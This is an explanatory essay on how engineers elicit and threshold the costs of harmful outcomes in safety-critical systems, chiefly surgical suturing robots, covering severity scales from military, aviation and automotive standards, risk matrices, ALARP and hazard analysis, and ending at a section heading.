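# Eliciting the costs of unforeseen outcomes in safety-critical systems with very large outcome spaces

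## Why the costs of all outcomes cannot be listed

Cost elicitation means asking people structured questions about how bad the possible results of a system's behaviour would be, and turning their answers into numbers that designers can use. This is manageable when there are few possible results. It is much harder for cyber-physical systems, which combine software with moving parts in a changing physical world. Examples include self-driving cars, aircraft collision-avoidance systems and suturing robots, which drive a curved needle through the edges of a wound, pull thread after it and tie a knot. Such machines can end up in far more situations than anyone could write down.

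The suturing robot's working conditions vary in many ways. Tissue differs in thickness and stiffness between patients and shifts while the robot works. The supervising surgeon may reposition the robot or take over. Instruments wear and jam, and the patient may bleed easily or have scars from an earlier operation. These factors also combine, and *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) reports that safety incidents with surgical robots often have several causes at once, including instrument malfunctions, the surgeon's actions and the patient's medical history. The incidents happen despite the robots' fail-safe mechanisms. Those incidents involved robots under a surgeon's control. According to *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026), surgeons still run operations in hospitals, and autonomous work on soft tissue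 remains preclinical.

A change of conditions can affect the steps of a robot's task unevenly. In *SutureBot*, Haworth, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained several robot controllers on 1,890 human demonstrations of suturing tasks on a practice pad. The best controller completed 3 of 10 stitches from start to finish without help. With different instruments, it picked up the needle in 1 of 10 attempts, down from 9, but drove the needle through the wound in 9 of 10, up from 8. Under dimmer light from the side, it picked up the needle in only 3 of 10 attempts, but pulled the thread through in 7 of 10, up from 4. With only ten trials per condition, the smaller differences may be chance, but the drop in needle pickup is very unlikely to be. The team changed one condition at a time, so the trials don't show how the controller would perform with new instruments under poor light.

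People also add to the range of possible outcomes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, built a robot that takes the assistant's role and holds the thread taut while a surgeon sews. In their benchmark, a tester held the thread still to keep the surgeon's variability out of the measurement, and the best controller caught the thread in 75% of trials. In a live trial with a surgeon, the same controller completed 92% of stitches. The two figures count different things, but a surgeon can adjust to a clumsy robot. Outcomes therefore depend on both the surgeon and the robot, and a list drawn up for the robot alone would miss some of them.

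### Outcome, cost, risk and uncertainty

An outcome is what a system's behaviour leads to, given its state and inputs. The outcome space is the set of all outcomes the system could produce, whether or not anyone has listed them. A cost is a number that measures how bad an outcome is for people, in a fixed unit such as deaths, money or lost days of health. Varshney and Alemzadeh count an unwanted outcome as a harm, and so as a safety issue, only if its cost exceeds a threshold. A hazard is a condition of the system, present before the outcome, that can lead to harm in some circumstances. For example, a worn needle-holder is a hazard. It may place a hundred good stitches before the needle slips and cuts an artery, and the cut artery is the outcome.

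Risk, in engineering, usually means expected cost. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 brought this meaning into risk analysis, and it is now standard in many disciplines, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If outcome *i* has probability *pᵢ* and cost *cᵢ*, then

R = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

In an invented example, only two outcomes of a single stitch have a cost. The thread tears through the tissue with probability 0.01, at a cost of 2 lost days of health. A piece of the needle breaks off and stays in the patient with probability 0.0001, at a cost of 500 days. The risk is 0.01 × 2 + 0.0001 × 500 = 0.07 days per stitch, and most of it comes from needle breakage, which a surgeon might never see in a whole career.

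Suppose the engineers know only that the chance of a broken needle lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The risk then lies between 0.025 and 0.52 days, a range of about twentyfold. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge that could in principle be obtained, even if doing so is infeasible. In a worse form of it, the possible outcomes themselves are unknown, as well as their probabilities, and *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) applies the word "uncertainty" to such cases. An unknown outcome is left out of the sum, and putting intervals around the other terms will not reveal it.

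Varshney and Alemzadeh use a definition of safety that covers both risk and uncertainty. They credit it to the engineering literature, in particular to *Principles of engineering safety* by Möller and Hansson (2008), who sorted 24 principles of safety engineering into four groups and argued that distinguishing risk from uncertainty makes important aspects of them easier to understand. Varshney (2016) gives the shortest version in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, defining safety as the "reduction or minimization of risk and uncertainty of harmful events".

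Hansson uses an imagined ship to argue that safety should not be defined simply as low risk. A risk analysis shows that the ship is practically unsinkable and that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they saved. Judged by expected cost, the lifeboats should be removed. Hansson argues that a good engineer would keep them, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous.

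Varshney and Alemzadeh distinguish risk from uncertainty, though they acknowledge that some decision theorists think probabilities can capture all uncertainty. On that view, analysts should include a probability that their own analysis is mistaken. Hansson doubts that a calculation can accurately correct for its own possible error. A more important problem for elicitation is that anyone who assigns a probability to "something not on the list" must also assign it a cost, which the list does not provide.

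### From four costs to 10²⁰ states

Listing the cost of every outcome can be a small task, as it is for a loan decision. The lender approves or refuses, and the applicant would or would not have repaid, which makes four combinations. The German credit data in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of datasets, comes with a complete cost table, which assigns 0 to either correct classification, 1 to classing a good customer as bad, and 5 to classing a bad customer as good. Each applicant is described by 20 attributes, so there are very many possible inputs, but the costs in the table don't depend on those attributes, and the lender needs only four numbers.

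Varshney and Alemzadeh judge that listing every outcome of a typical cyber-physical system is almost impossible, and that finding a cost for each one would be harder still. For surgical robots, they make the milder claim that eliciting every cost is "not straightforward". They argue from the size of the outcome space without giving a count, but a rough one is easy to make.

Haworth and colleagues log seven variables for each of the robot's two arms: six for the position and orientation of the instrument and one for the opening angle of its jaws. That makes 14 variables at every instant, and the position and orientation of the needle would add six more. If the range of each of these 20 variables were divided into ten values, there would be 10²⁰ distinct states. A panel that judged one state per second without stopping would take about 3 trillion years to finish, more than 200 times the age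 of the universe.

Ten values per variable are also too coarse. Across a workspace 10 cm wide (an invented figure), each step would be 1 cm, much larger than the 1.5 mm by which the best SutureBot controller missed its intended entry point on average. Using 1 mm steps for the nine position variables raises the count to 10²⁹. Each state also describes only one instant, and the result for the patient depends on a whole sequence of states. If the robot had two possible moves each second, a three-minute stitch could run in 2¹⁸⁰ ways, more than 10⁵⁴.

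The count overstates the difficulty because many of these states are physically impossible, many are harmless, and others are so alike that one cost would serve for millions of them. Designers therefore group outcomes into event types, such as "instrument fragment falls into patient", and give each type one cost. They also write cost functions, which are rules a controller uses to score states, actions or events that no person has looked at. Such a rule may need only a few numbers, but somebody still has to find out whether it gives sensible costs in the states nobody inspected, and there are too many to inspect them all.

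In another respect, the count understates the problem, because the 20 variables describe the instruments and the needle but not the patient. Haworth and colleagues name tissue trauma and suture tension among the clinical measures that future work will need to consider. These account for much of the harm a bad stitch does to a patient, and nobody can determine them from the positions of the arms.

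### Three separate difficulties

Three separate problems prevent anyone from listing the costs of all outcomes. There are too many outcomes, people disagree about the costs of some that are listed, and there are some outcomes nobody has thought of. Solving one of these problems may not help with the others.

The 10²⁰ states are too many to assess one by one. Any single state is easy to describe, and a surgeon who saw it, together with the relevant facts about the patient, could say roughly how bad it was. Grouping, sampling and computer search all help with this problem because the only constraint is time.

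People can disagree about costs even when there are only four outcomes. Varshney observes that a loan applicant wants approval whatever the prospects of repayment, the lender wants it only where repayment is likely, and society wants the system not to discriminate against protected groups. Varshney and Alemzadeh encountered this conflict in a project on loans for solar panels for the rural poor in India. Surnames there strongly indicate religion and caste, and including them made the predictions a couple of percentage points more accurate but the decisions less fair. The four outcomes were therefore a complete list only for the lender, since the cost to society also depends on who the applicant is. Similarly, when a procedure with a suturing robot is abandoned, the surgeon, patient and hospital may agree on every fact, including the longer scar and the extra hour in theatre, and still disagree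 about the cost, so searching through more states will not resolve the disagreement.

Other outcomes are missing because nobody has thought of them, so the grid has no variable for them. The 20 numbers do not include whether the patient takes a blood-thinning drug, and a finer grid would not add it. Hansson gives the example of drivers with better brakes who have driven faster or braked later, a reaction that no test of the brakes alone would reveal. Decision theorists sometimes speak of decisions "under ignorance" when they have no information about probabilities, according to an earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The position is worse with an unforeseen outcome, because nobody has even named the thing that would need a probability. "Unforeseen" here means only that the outcome was not on the designers' list when they set the costs, even if a theatre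 nurse could have told them about it.

When an accident or a search reveals an unforeseen outcome, that outcome still needs a cost, and people may disagree about the figure.

### What average training loss leaves out

It might seem that a robot which learns from data could do without all this, since its error on the data already measures how well it performs. In the usual formulation, a learned function *h* receives a situation *x*, such as a camera image, and produces a prediction *h(x)*. A loss function *L* compares the prediction with the correct answer *y*. Training looks for the *h* with the smallest average loss over *m* examples:

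average loss = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Varshney's objection to relying on this average begins with *L*, an abstract distance between two values with no built-in connection to injury. If the robot misjudges the depth of the tissue by 1 mm, squared error gives a loss of 1 whether the mistake is over fat or over an artery. To tell these mistakes apart, the loss would have to depend on the situation *x* as well as the size of the error, and somebody would have to supply the human costs.

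The average also leaves out situations without data. If no demonstration shows bleeding tissue, the average stays the same whatever the robot does in bleeding tissue. The robot's behaviour there depends on the assumptions its designers built into the model. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that surgical training data often come from well-trained surgeons performing a select set of tasks, such as elementary suturing gestures. Simulation has not yet filled the gap. *Simulation of Surgical Suturing Using Position-Based Dynamics and the Material Point Method* (2026) finds that much of the earlier work on autonomous suturing relied on flat or rigid models of tissue, which leave out its deformation and resistance.

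Data collected in the right setting can still miss rare events. The SutureBot dataset contains 310 demonstrations of driving the needle through the wound. If an event occurred once in 1,000 throws (an invented frequency), the probability that 310 independent throws would not include it is 0.999³¹⁰, or about 73%. The robot's later patients are also a small sample. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the harm in a small number of real cases may be much larger than the long-run average, even for a model that minimises that average.

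In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) measured how far a controller's error on data can diverge from its performance on a low-cost robot arm that picks up a ball and drops it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of controller on 12 to 200 demonstrations and compared their error on 25 held-out demonstrations with their success in 930 runs on the arm. The controller with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. In 96% of its runs the arm never left its rest position, a failure that cannot appear in the held-out demonstrations because the demonstrator always moved. Cutting the idle opening seconds from the training data raised success from 5% to 49%, while held-out error became slightly worse.

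This evidence comes from one task in one laboratory. The room was darker during the runs than during the recordings, and part of the reversed ranking comes from scoring the controllers over different lengths of time. For another controller, the held-out error predicted success well among the runs in which the arm started. The error was misleading only in a situation that the data did not contain. Haworth and colleagues chose the final version of each suturing controller by its lowest evaluation loss, so a similar problem could have affected their choice. Even a perfect forecast of success would leave the costs of the outcomes unknown. A success rate counts a suturing robot that never starts and one that stops with the needle halfway through a blood vessel as one failure each, although the first wastes a few minutes and the second may injure the patient.

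Designers who face these difficulties first decide which outcomes are costly enough to be safety issues. They search for dangerous outcomes without listing every state, and obtain costs for them from people and accident records. They then build a cost function and check which risks a controller following it would accept. They must still assign costs to outcomes nobody has described and design the machine for situations the cost function does not cover. Because time is limited throughout, they must also choose which outcomes to examine first.

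## Deciding which outcomes are costly enough to be safety issues

Before designers can set a harm threshold, they have to decide which kinds of harm they are responsible for. Hansson asks "safe against what?" and uses bridges as an example. People hold engineers responsible if a bridge collapses. But people also fall while climbing on bridges, throw things at the boats below, commit crimes in the dark corners underneath and jump to their deaths, and designers have not traditionally been held responsible for most of this. Hansson notes that designers can often solve problems that later users can hardly solve, which is a reason to widen their responsibility. A reason not to widen it is that nobody can foresee every way people will use or misuse a bridge.

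The makers of a suturing robot face the same choice. They will certainly count a torn blood vessel. It is less obvious whether they should count injuries that occur when a surgeon uses the robot on a kind of tissue it was not designed for, when a hospital skips maintenance, or when someone breaks into the software. Each category they include adds many outcomes that someone must then identify and assign a cost to.

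Standards bodies differ on which outcomes count as safety issues. The US Department of Defense includes death, injury, occupational illness, damage to equipment or property, and damage to the environment. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronics in cars, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. It excludes fire and electric shock unless a malfunction directly causes them, and it can also exclude a crash in which every system does what its designers intended but two of them interact badly. This boundary is awkward for machines that learn from data, because a controller that drives a needle into an artery may have no fault in the ordinary sense.

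### Severity classes

Most safety standards sort harmful events into severity classes and set stricter requirements for the higher classes, which gives designers several thresholds instead of one.

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, sorts mishaps into four severity classes. A Catastrophic mishap could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A Critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, do significant but reversible environmental damage, or cause a loss of between $1 million and $10 million. A Marginal one could make someone miss at least one day of work or cause a loss of at least $100,000, and anything less severe is Negligible. A mishap has to meet only one of a class's criteria, so a $10 million loss in which nobody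 is hurt is in the same class as a death.

The Department calls the top two classes "safety-critical" and the bottom two "safety-related". Strictly, then, its scheme sets no minimum severity, since even an injury that causes no lost workdays is safety-related. In practice, the important division is between Critical and Marginal. For the top two classes, for instance, designers should avoid relying on warning signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone.

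Regulators of large aircraft also assign a permitted frequency to each class. The figures below come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on showing that an aircraft's systems are safe enough.

| Class of failure | Effect on passengers and others | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
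| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The descriptions of the top three classes have been part of US law since August 2024 (*14 C.F.R. § 25.4*). The numbers are only guidance. Meeting them gives an applicant some evidence of compliance but not necessarily enough, and the applicant must also show that no single failure leads to a Catastrophic condition. The FAA asks for no calculation for Minor failures, so the harm threshold effectively lies between Minor and Major.

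A failure can also be classed as Major without hurting anyone, if it causes a "significant reduction in safety margins" or significantly increases the crew's workload. This is useful when there are too many possible outcomes to trace each one to its end. For example, if a suturing robot's camera image is blurred, the operation might still succeed, or it might go wrong in many ways. An analyst can class the blurred image by how much it weakens the surgeon's ability to catch a mistake, without tracing any of those outcomes.

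The FAA exempts certain failures of emergency lighting and evacuation equipment from its probability limits. So many factors can lead to an evacuation that nobody can work out the probability of each scenario, even in a field with decades of records and a strong preference for quantitative analysis. For this equipment, the agency instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations.

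Car makers rate a failure's severity, exposure and controllability under ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), the part of ISO 26262 that covers risk assessment. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries, survival uncertain). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm. Together, the ratings give either "quality management", meaning that ordinary quality control is enough, or an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard presents this as a table, but when all three ratings are 1 or above, the result depends only on their sum. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives quality management.

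One method in the standard sets a numerical threshold for the bottom of the severity scale, using the Abbreviated Injury Scale, on which doctors grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (the worst). If the chance of any injury on that scale is below 10%, the event is S0 and does not count as safety-related. An event is S2 if the chance of an injury of grade 3 or worse is above 10%, and S3 if the chance of a grade 5 or 6 injury is above 10%. The 2018 edition was still the published version in March 2026, when ISO closed comments on a working draft of a new Part 1.

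Surgical robots, including the suturing robot, come under ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), which ISO confirmed as current in March 2025, requires manufacturers to estimate the probability and severity of each harm and judge the result against criteria for acceptable risk. It sets no harm threshold, so manufacturers have to write those criteria themselves. The companion guidance, ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), also covers risks whose probability nobody can estimate.

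### Classifying three events

Suppose the maker of the robot borrowed a scale from another industry and applied it to three invented events. In the first, the robot fails to start and the surgeon sews by hand, losing five minutes. In the second, the tip of the needle breaks off and stays in the patient, who needs another operation and two weeks off work but recovers fully. In the third, the needle cuts an artery and the patient dies.

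For each event, the analyst finds the most severe class whose wording fits the patient's injury, then checks whether any other criterion would give a more severe class.

| Event | Military scale | Aircraft scale | Car scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot fails to start | Negligible | No safety effect | S0 |
| Needle tip left in patient | Marginal | Hazardous | S1 or S2 |
| Artery cut, patient dies | Catastrophic | Hazardous | S3 |

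The three scales rate the broken needle differently. On the military scale it isn't Critical, because the patient has no permanent disability and only one person goes to hospital, not the required three. The lost work days make it Marginal, two classes below a death. On the aircraft scale, a second operation is plausibly a serious injury to one person, which is Hazardous. A single death is also Hazardous, because Catastrophic requires at least two. The FAA wrote this scale for machines that can kill hundreds of people at once, so it had little need to separate one serious injury from one death, but a surgeon would want that distinction more than any other. On the car scale, the rating depends on whether the chance of a grade 3 injury exceeds 10%.

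Controllability also affects the level. A robot drives a needle in every operation, so exposure is E4. If the surgeon is watching and can normally step in (C2), the broken needle at S1 totals 7 and is rated A, and the cut artery totals 9 and is rated C. If nobody can intervene (C3), the ratings rise to B and D. Greater autonomy therefore moves each event up a level, even though the injuries are the same.

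A manufacturer writing its own scale might do better to define classes by what the patient goes through: no treatment, extra treatment in the same operation, a second operation, permanent impairment, or death. If the threshold lay between the first two classes, the failure to start would no longer count as a safety issue, but the other events would. Even then, an event type such as "needle tip breaks off" covers outcomes of very different severity. A surgeon who sees the break may remove the fragment within a minute. An analyst who classes the event type by its worst plausible result will overstate the severity of most cases, while one who uses the typical result will understate the few that matter most.

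### Whether the harm has to be immediate

Varshney and Alemzadeh propose that designers decide whether a machine learning system raises safety issues by asking whether the immediate human cost of an unwanted outcome is severe enough to be a harm. Surgical robots and self-driving cars clearly meet this criterion. So do many systems that help people make decisions about loans, parole or medical treatment, since their effects reach people almost at once.

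The test excludes what Varshney and Alemzadeh call data products, such as advertising systems and spam filters. In their example, someone who sees an advertisement for a lower-paying job instead of a higher-paying one may have a lower quality of life some years later as a result. They do not treat this "delayed and only hypothetical consequence" as a safety issue. They also consider uncertainty, the other half of their definition of safety, less of a concern for these products, because companies can train them on billions of examples and measure their average performance over millions of clicks.

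A good objection to this is that a harm can be delayed without being hypothetical, and delay alone does not exclude a harm from safety engineering. Nuclear regulators have limited radiation exposure since the 1950s, even though a cancer may appear decades after the dose and nobody can say which worker will get it. The Department of Defense includes occupational illness in its definition of a mishap. If a suturing robot pulls stitches slightly too tight, the wound might look perfect in theatre and open a week later, and this should also count as a safety problem.

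Small harms to many people can also add up. If an advertising system took a thousandth of a healthy day from each of 10 million people (invented figures), the total loss would be 10,000 days, twenty times the loss from the broken needle in the earlier example. A designer who applied the threshold to each person separately would miss this harm. Whether it should count as a safety issue is partly an ethical question, since some people think that no number of trivial losses adds up to a grave one. The designer would be taking a side on that question, perhaps without noticing.

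The objection that the cost is hypothetical is stronger. The link between radiation and cancer is well established, while the link between one advertisement and a worse life is speculative. That is a reason to study the link, but it doesn't show that the cost is low. The immediate-cost test is therefore better for quickly identifying systems that clearly need safety engineering than for dismissing the rest. The FAA is more careful with such systems. It exempts in-flight entertainment from the main requirement to function properly, because a passenger who can't watch a film is in no danger, but the manufacturer must still show that the screens won't start a fire or expose anyone to high voltage.

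Public tolerance doesn't follow a single cost scale either. Varshney and Alemzadeh contrast hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles with tens in commercial aircraft, and conclude that what people accept as safe is subjective. Their figures are rough, and the road figure is too low: the World Health Organization estimated 1.19 million road deaths for 2021. Both figures are also totals, and people make far more journeys by car than by plane, so part of the gap reflects use rather than tolerance. Still, it is hard to imagine an airline industry surviving a million deaths a year, however many people flew. A designer who used the accepted accident rate as the harm threshold would set very different thresholds for a flying taxi depending on whether it was classed as a taxi or an aircraft.

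### Risk matrices

Risk depends on probability as well as severity, and safety teams commonly combine the two in a risk matrix. This is a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other, and each cell has a rating such as Low, Medium or High. In the Department of Defense's matrix, a Catastrophic mishap that is likely to happen often is rated High, and a Negligible one that is very unlikely is rated Low. The ratings determine who may accept the risk and which hazards get attention.

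*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, is the best-known criticism of risk matrices. It shows that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose one probability band runs from 0.01 to 0.1 and the next from 0.1 to 1, and a single cost band runs from 10 to 100. A hazard with probability 0.09 and cost 90 has an expected cost of 8.1. Another, with probability 0.11 and cost 11, has an expected cost of about 1.2. The second hazard ranks higher because it is in the same cost band and a higher probability band, although its expected cost is only about one-seventh of the first hazard's.

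Cox also objected that a matrix gives the same rating to very different risks. In an extreme case, the Department's matrix rates as Medium both a Negligible mishap that happens often and a Catastrophic one that is Improbable, which generally means a chance below one in a million. A $50,000 loss that happened ten times in the life of a machine would cost $500,000, while a $10 million loss with a chance of one in a million has an expected cost of $10. A manager with a fixed budget could not use the ratings to decide which of these hazards to fix first.

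Defenders of matrices can reply that the misranking example is rather contrived. A team that could tell a probability of 0.09 from one of 0.11 would not need a matrix, and in most projects the difference is far smaller than the error in the estimates. The possible misranking is also limited. Expected costs run from 0.1 to 10 in one of the example's cells and from 1 to 100 in the other, so the matrix can never rank a hazard above one with more than ten times its expected cost. If hazards were spread evenly over each cell on a logarithmic scale, the matrix would misorder a random pair, one from each cell, only once in 24 times. Finer bands would further reduce the size of the possible errors.

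This reply depends on how the hazards are distributed, and Cox answered it. In many systems, more frequent mishaps tend to be less severe. For example, consider a two-by-two matrix in which probability and cost each run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5, and in which every hazard's probability and cost add up to 0.75. Hazards that score below 0.5 on both are rated Low, and those that score above 0.5 on one are rated Medium. But a Low hazard that scores 0.375 on both has an expected cost of 0.14, while a Medium hazard that scores 0.65 on one and 0.10 on the other has an expected cost of 0.065. Every Low hazard in this set has a larger expected cost than every Medium one. Cox called such a matrix worse than useless, since a coin toss would rank a Low and a Medium hazard correctly half the time.

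The suturing robot looks like this case, because it often drops threads but very rarely cuts an artery. A matrix is still a reasonable way to get surgeons and engineers to state their assumptions in the same meeting, and to separate hazards that are several bands apart. Even rough numerical estimates are better for choosing between hazards that are close together or for dividing a budget. A matrix also ranks only the hazards that someone has entered in it, so it doesn't help with unforeseen ones.

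### "Reasonably practicable" and expected value

After identifying the serious risks, designers must decide how much to spend on reducing them. If they go by expected value, they add a safety measure when it prevents more harm than it costs, with the harm expressed in money. British law requires more. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about rock falls in mines, Lord Justice Asquith distinguished what is "reasonably practicable" from what is "physically possible". An employer could stop reducing a risk only when the money, time and trouble needed to remove it were greatly out of proportion to the risk.

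The resulting rule is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *As Low As Reasonably Practicable (ALARP) Risk-informed Decision Framework* (Haine, 2015), a staff paper for California's utilities regulator, explains how the rule divides risks into three regions. British guidance treats a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, as intolerable except in extraordinary circumstances. The limit is higher for workers because they accept the danger and are paid for it. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further spending would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

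For accidents that could kill many people, the limits become lines on a graph of frequency against number of deaths. Haine gives them a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes, so the permitted frequency falls tenfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. These lines have the same purpose as a risk matrix, and Haine shows that a matrix gets closer to them as its number of cells increases.

In a hypothetical example, a guard for the robot's needle-holder costs $300,000 and prevents harm worth $100,000. A manufacturer that only compared expected values would leave it off. Under ALARP, the manufacturer has to fit it unless a cost three times the benefit counts as grossly disproportionate. Asquith gave no ratio for gross disproportion, so the rule favours safety but regulators and courts have to decide how strongly.

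ALARP also depends on the calculated risk being right. In Hansson's example of a practically unsinkable ship, the cost of lifeboats is grossly disproportionate to the calculated risk. ALARP would still require them, but only because, in Haine's account, even a broadly acceptable risk has to meet industry best practice. That practice protects the passengers if the analysis is wrong, but few such practices exist for a new kind of machine.

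NASA has a related principle, "as safe as reasonably practicable". Its engineers regard life as in some sense beyond price, and so they resist setting a money value on a crew and then trading it against other goals. Yet any decision to launch implies some such value. Everett (2026), in *An Expected Value Approach to “As Safe as Reasonably Practicable”*, proposes a way round this. Suppose that a mission returns value *R* if it succeeds, costs *C*, succeeds with probability *P*, and kills the crew if it fails. If *L* is the value of the crew's lives, the expected value is

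E = P × R − C − (1 − P) × L

Plain expected value fixes *L* beforehand and picks the design with the largest *E*. Everett instead sets *E* to zero, the point at which the mission is barely worth flying, and solves for *L*:

L = (P × R − C) / (1 − P)

This is the highest value the crew's lives could have before the mission stopped being worthwhile with that design. Everett picks the design with the highest such value. The table compares three invented designs for a mission worth $1,000 million. All amounts are in millions of dollars, and in the fourth column the crew's lives are valued at 50.

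| Design | Chance of success | Cost | Expected value | Highest supportable value of the crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.980 | 300 | 679 | 34,000 |
| Improved | 0.990 | 400 | 589.5 | 59,000 |
| Most reliable | 0.995 | 800 | 194.75 | 39,000 |

Under plain expected value, the basic design is best, and the improved one would be better only if the crew's lives were worth more than $9,000 million. Everett's rule leads to the improved design, which halves the chance of losing the crew. NASA's older approach was to increase safety until cost or performance became intolerable, which would lead to the most reliable design if the budget allowed $800 million.

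Everett's method avoids an argument about the value of a life, but its answer depends on the value of the mission. If *R* were $2,000 million in this example, the most reliable design would be the best choice instead. Everett acknowledges that *R* is hard to know for missions of discovery and suggests showing how the choice changes with *R*. The method also doesn't determine whether the risk is acceptable at all, and it can only compare designs that somebody has proposed. To apply it to a suturing robot, designers would have to replace the zero, which stands for not flying, with the value of the realistic alternative, a surgeon sewing by hand. They would also need separate terms for the many ways an operation can fail without killing the patient.

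### Thresholds for general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have a much larger outcome space than any of these machines. If each piece of text can be any of 100,000 possibilities, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies just 100 pieces long. The harm also depends on how someone uses the reply, since the same paragraph of chemistry may help a student or a poisoner. Developers therefore cannot sort replies into severity classes in advance, so they have tended to start from a few kinds of disaster and ask which capabilities could lead to them.

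OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sets out criteria in its April 2025 version for deciding which AI capabilities to track. OpenAI tracks a capability if tests can measure it and it could plausibly lead to harm that is severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Three areas met the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

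The last criterion resembles Varshney and Alemzadeh's immediate-cost test, but it also covers slow harms that nobody can reverse. The requirement that tests can measure the capability is harder to defend as a way of deciding what is dangerous, because a capability can be just as dangerous when no test for it exists. OpenAI partly allowed for this with a second list of areas that did not yet meet the criteria but needed more research.

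State legislators have set lower thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it that December after agreeing to amend it along the lines of California's law.

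These figures are far above those in older fields. The Department of Defense classifies one death as Catastrophic, and the FAA classifies two that way. The FAA's classes also cover harms as minor as a passenger's discomfort, whereas the laws on AI leave smaller harms to other rules, such as ordinary liability. Like the immediate-cost test, these laws also miss harm that is spread out. If a chatbot contributed to one death in each of a thousand unconnected conversations, the total harm would be twenty times that in California's definition, but it wouldn't meet the definition because no single incident involved more than one person.

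## Finding dangerous outcomes without listing every state

Designers can apply a harm threshold only to outcomes they know about. Hazard analysis, the branch of safety engineering that looks for dangerous outcomes before they happen, can find them without listing all 10²⁰ states of the suturing robot. Analysts write down the few results that nobody wants, such as an injured patient, and work back to the conditions and actions that could produce them. The list stays short because it depends on what people value rather than on how the machine works. Analysts can then ignore any state that leads to none of the listed results.

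Engineers also use older methods that start from the parts of a machine or the steps of a process, but each tends to miss a particular kind of danger.

### Failures, deviations and fault trees

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts take each part of a machine, or each step of a procedure, list the ways it could fail, and trace the effects upwards through the system. For the suturing robot, one entry might be that the needle-holder's grip weakens, so the needle rotates in the jaws and enters the tissue at the wrong angle. Analysts consider one failure at a time, so they cannot assess failures that happen together or share a cause, a weakness noted in *A Simulation-Based Approach to Aid Development of Software-Based Hardware Failure Detection*. Checking the combinations soon becomes impractical, because a machine with 100 failure modes has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three.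 This limitation is serious for surgical robots, whose safety incidents often have several causes.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team looks for deviations by combining guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with each quantity the design is meant to control. For thread tension, "more" suggests a stitch that cuts off blood to the wound's edges, and "less" suggests a wound that gapes. The guide words prompt people to consider deviations they might otherwise skip. But the robot can also do harm without any deviation if the intended tension is wrong for fragile tissue.

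To draw a fault tree, analysts put one unwanted event at the top, such as "needle cuts artery", and ask what could cause it. They join causes with AND where all of them are necessary and with OR where any one is enough, and continue down to events they treat as basic. They then look for the cut sets, the combinations of basic events that would cause the top event. Finding these requires no failure rates, according to *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020), so the method is useful when a machine is new.

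Fault trees can understate a risk when causes are connected. Suppose the controller steers the needle towards an artery in 1 of 1,000 stitches and the surgeon misses the mistake 1 time in 20 (invented figures). If the two events are independent, the needle cuts an artery in 1 of 20,000 stitches. But if a blurred camera image causes the controller's mistake and also hides it from the surgeon, the true figure could be close to 1 in 1,000. An analyst can add the blurred image to the tree, but only if they think of it.

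Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects more broadly to using FMEA and fault trees for AI. Engineers developed these methods for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software fails systematically. A design mistake causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions recur, and only a design change removes it. Khlaaf adds that analyzing parts separately misses failures that emerge from the system as a whole, and recommends system-level methods instead.

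### Working back from losses

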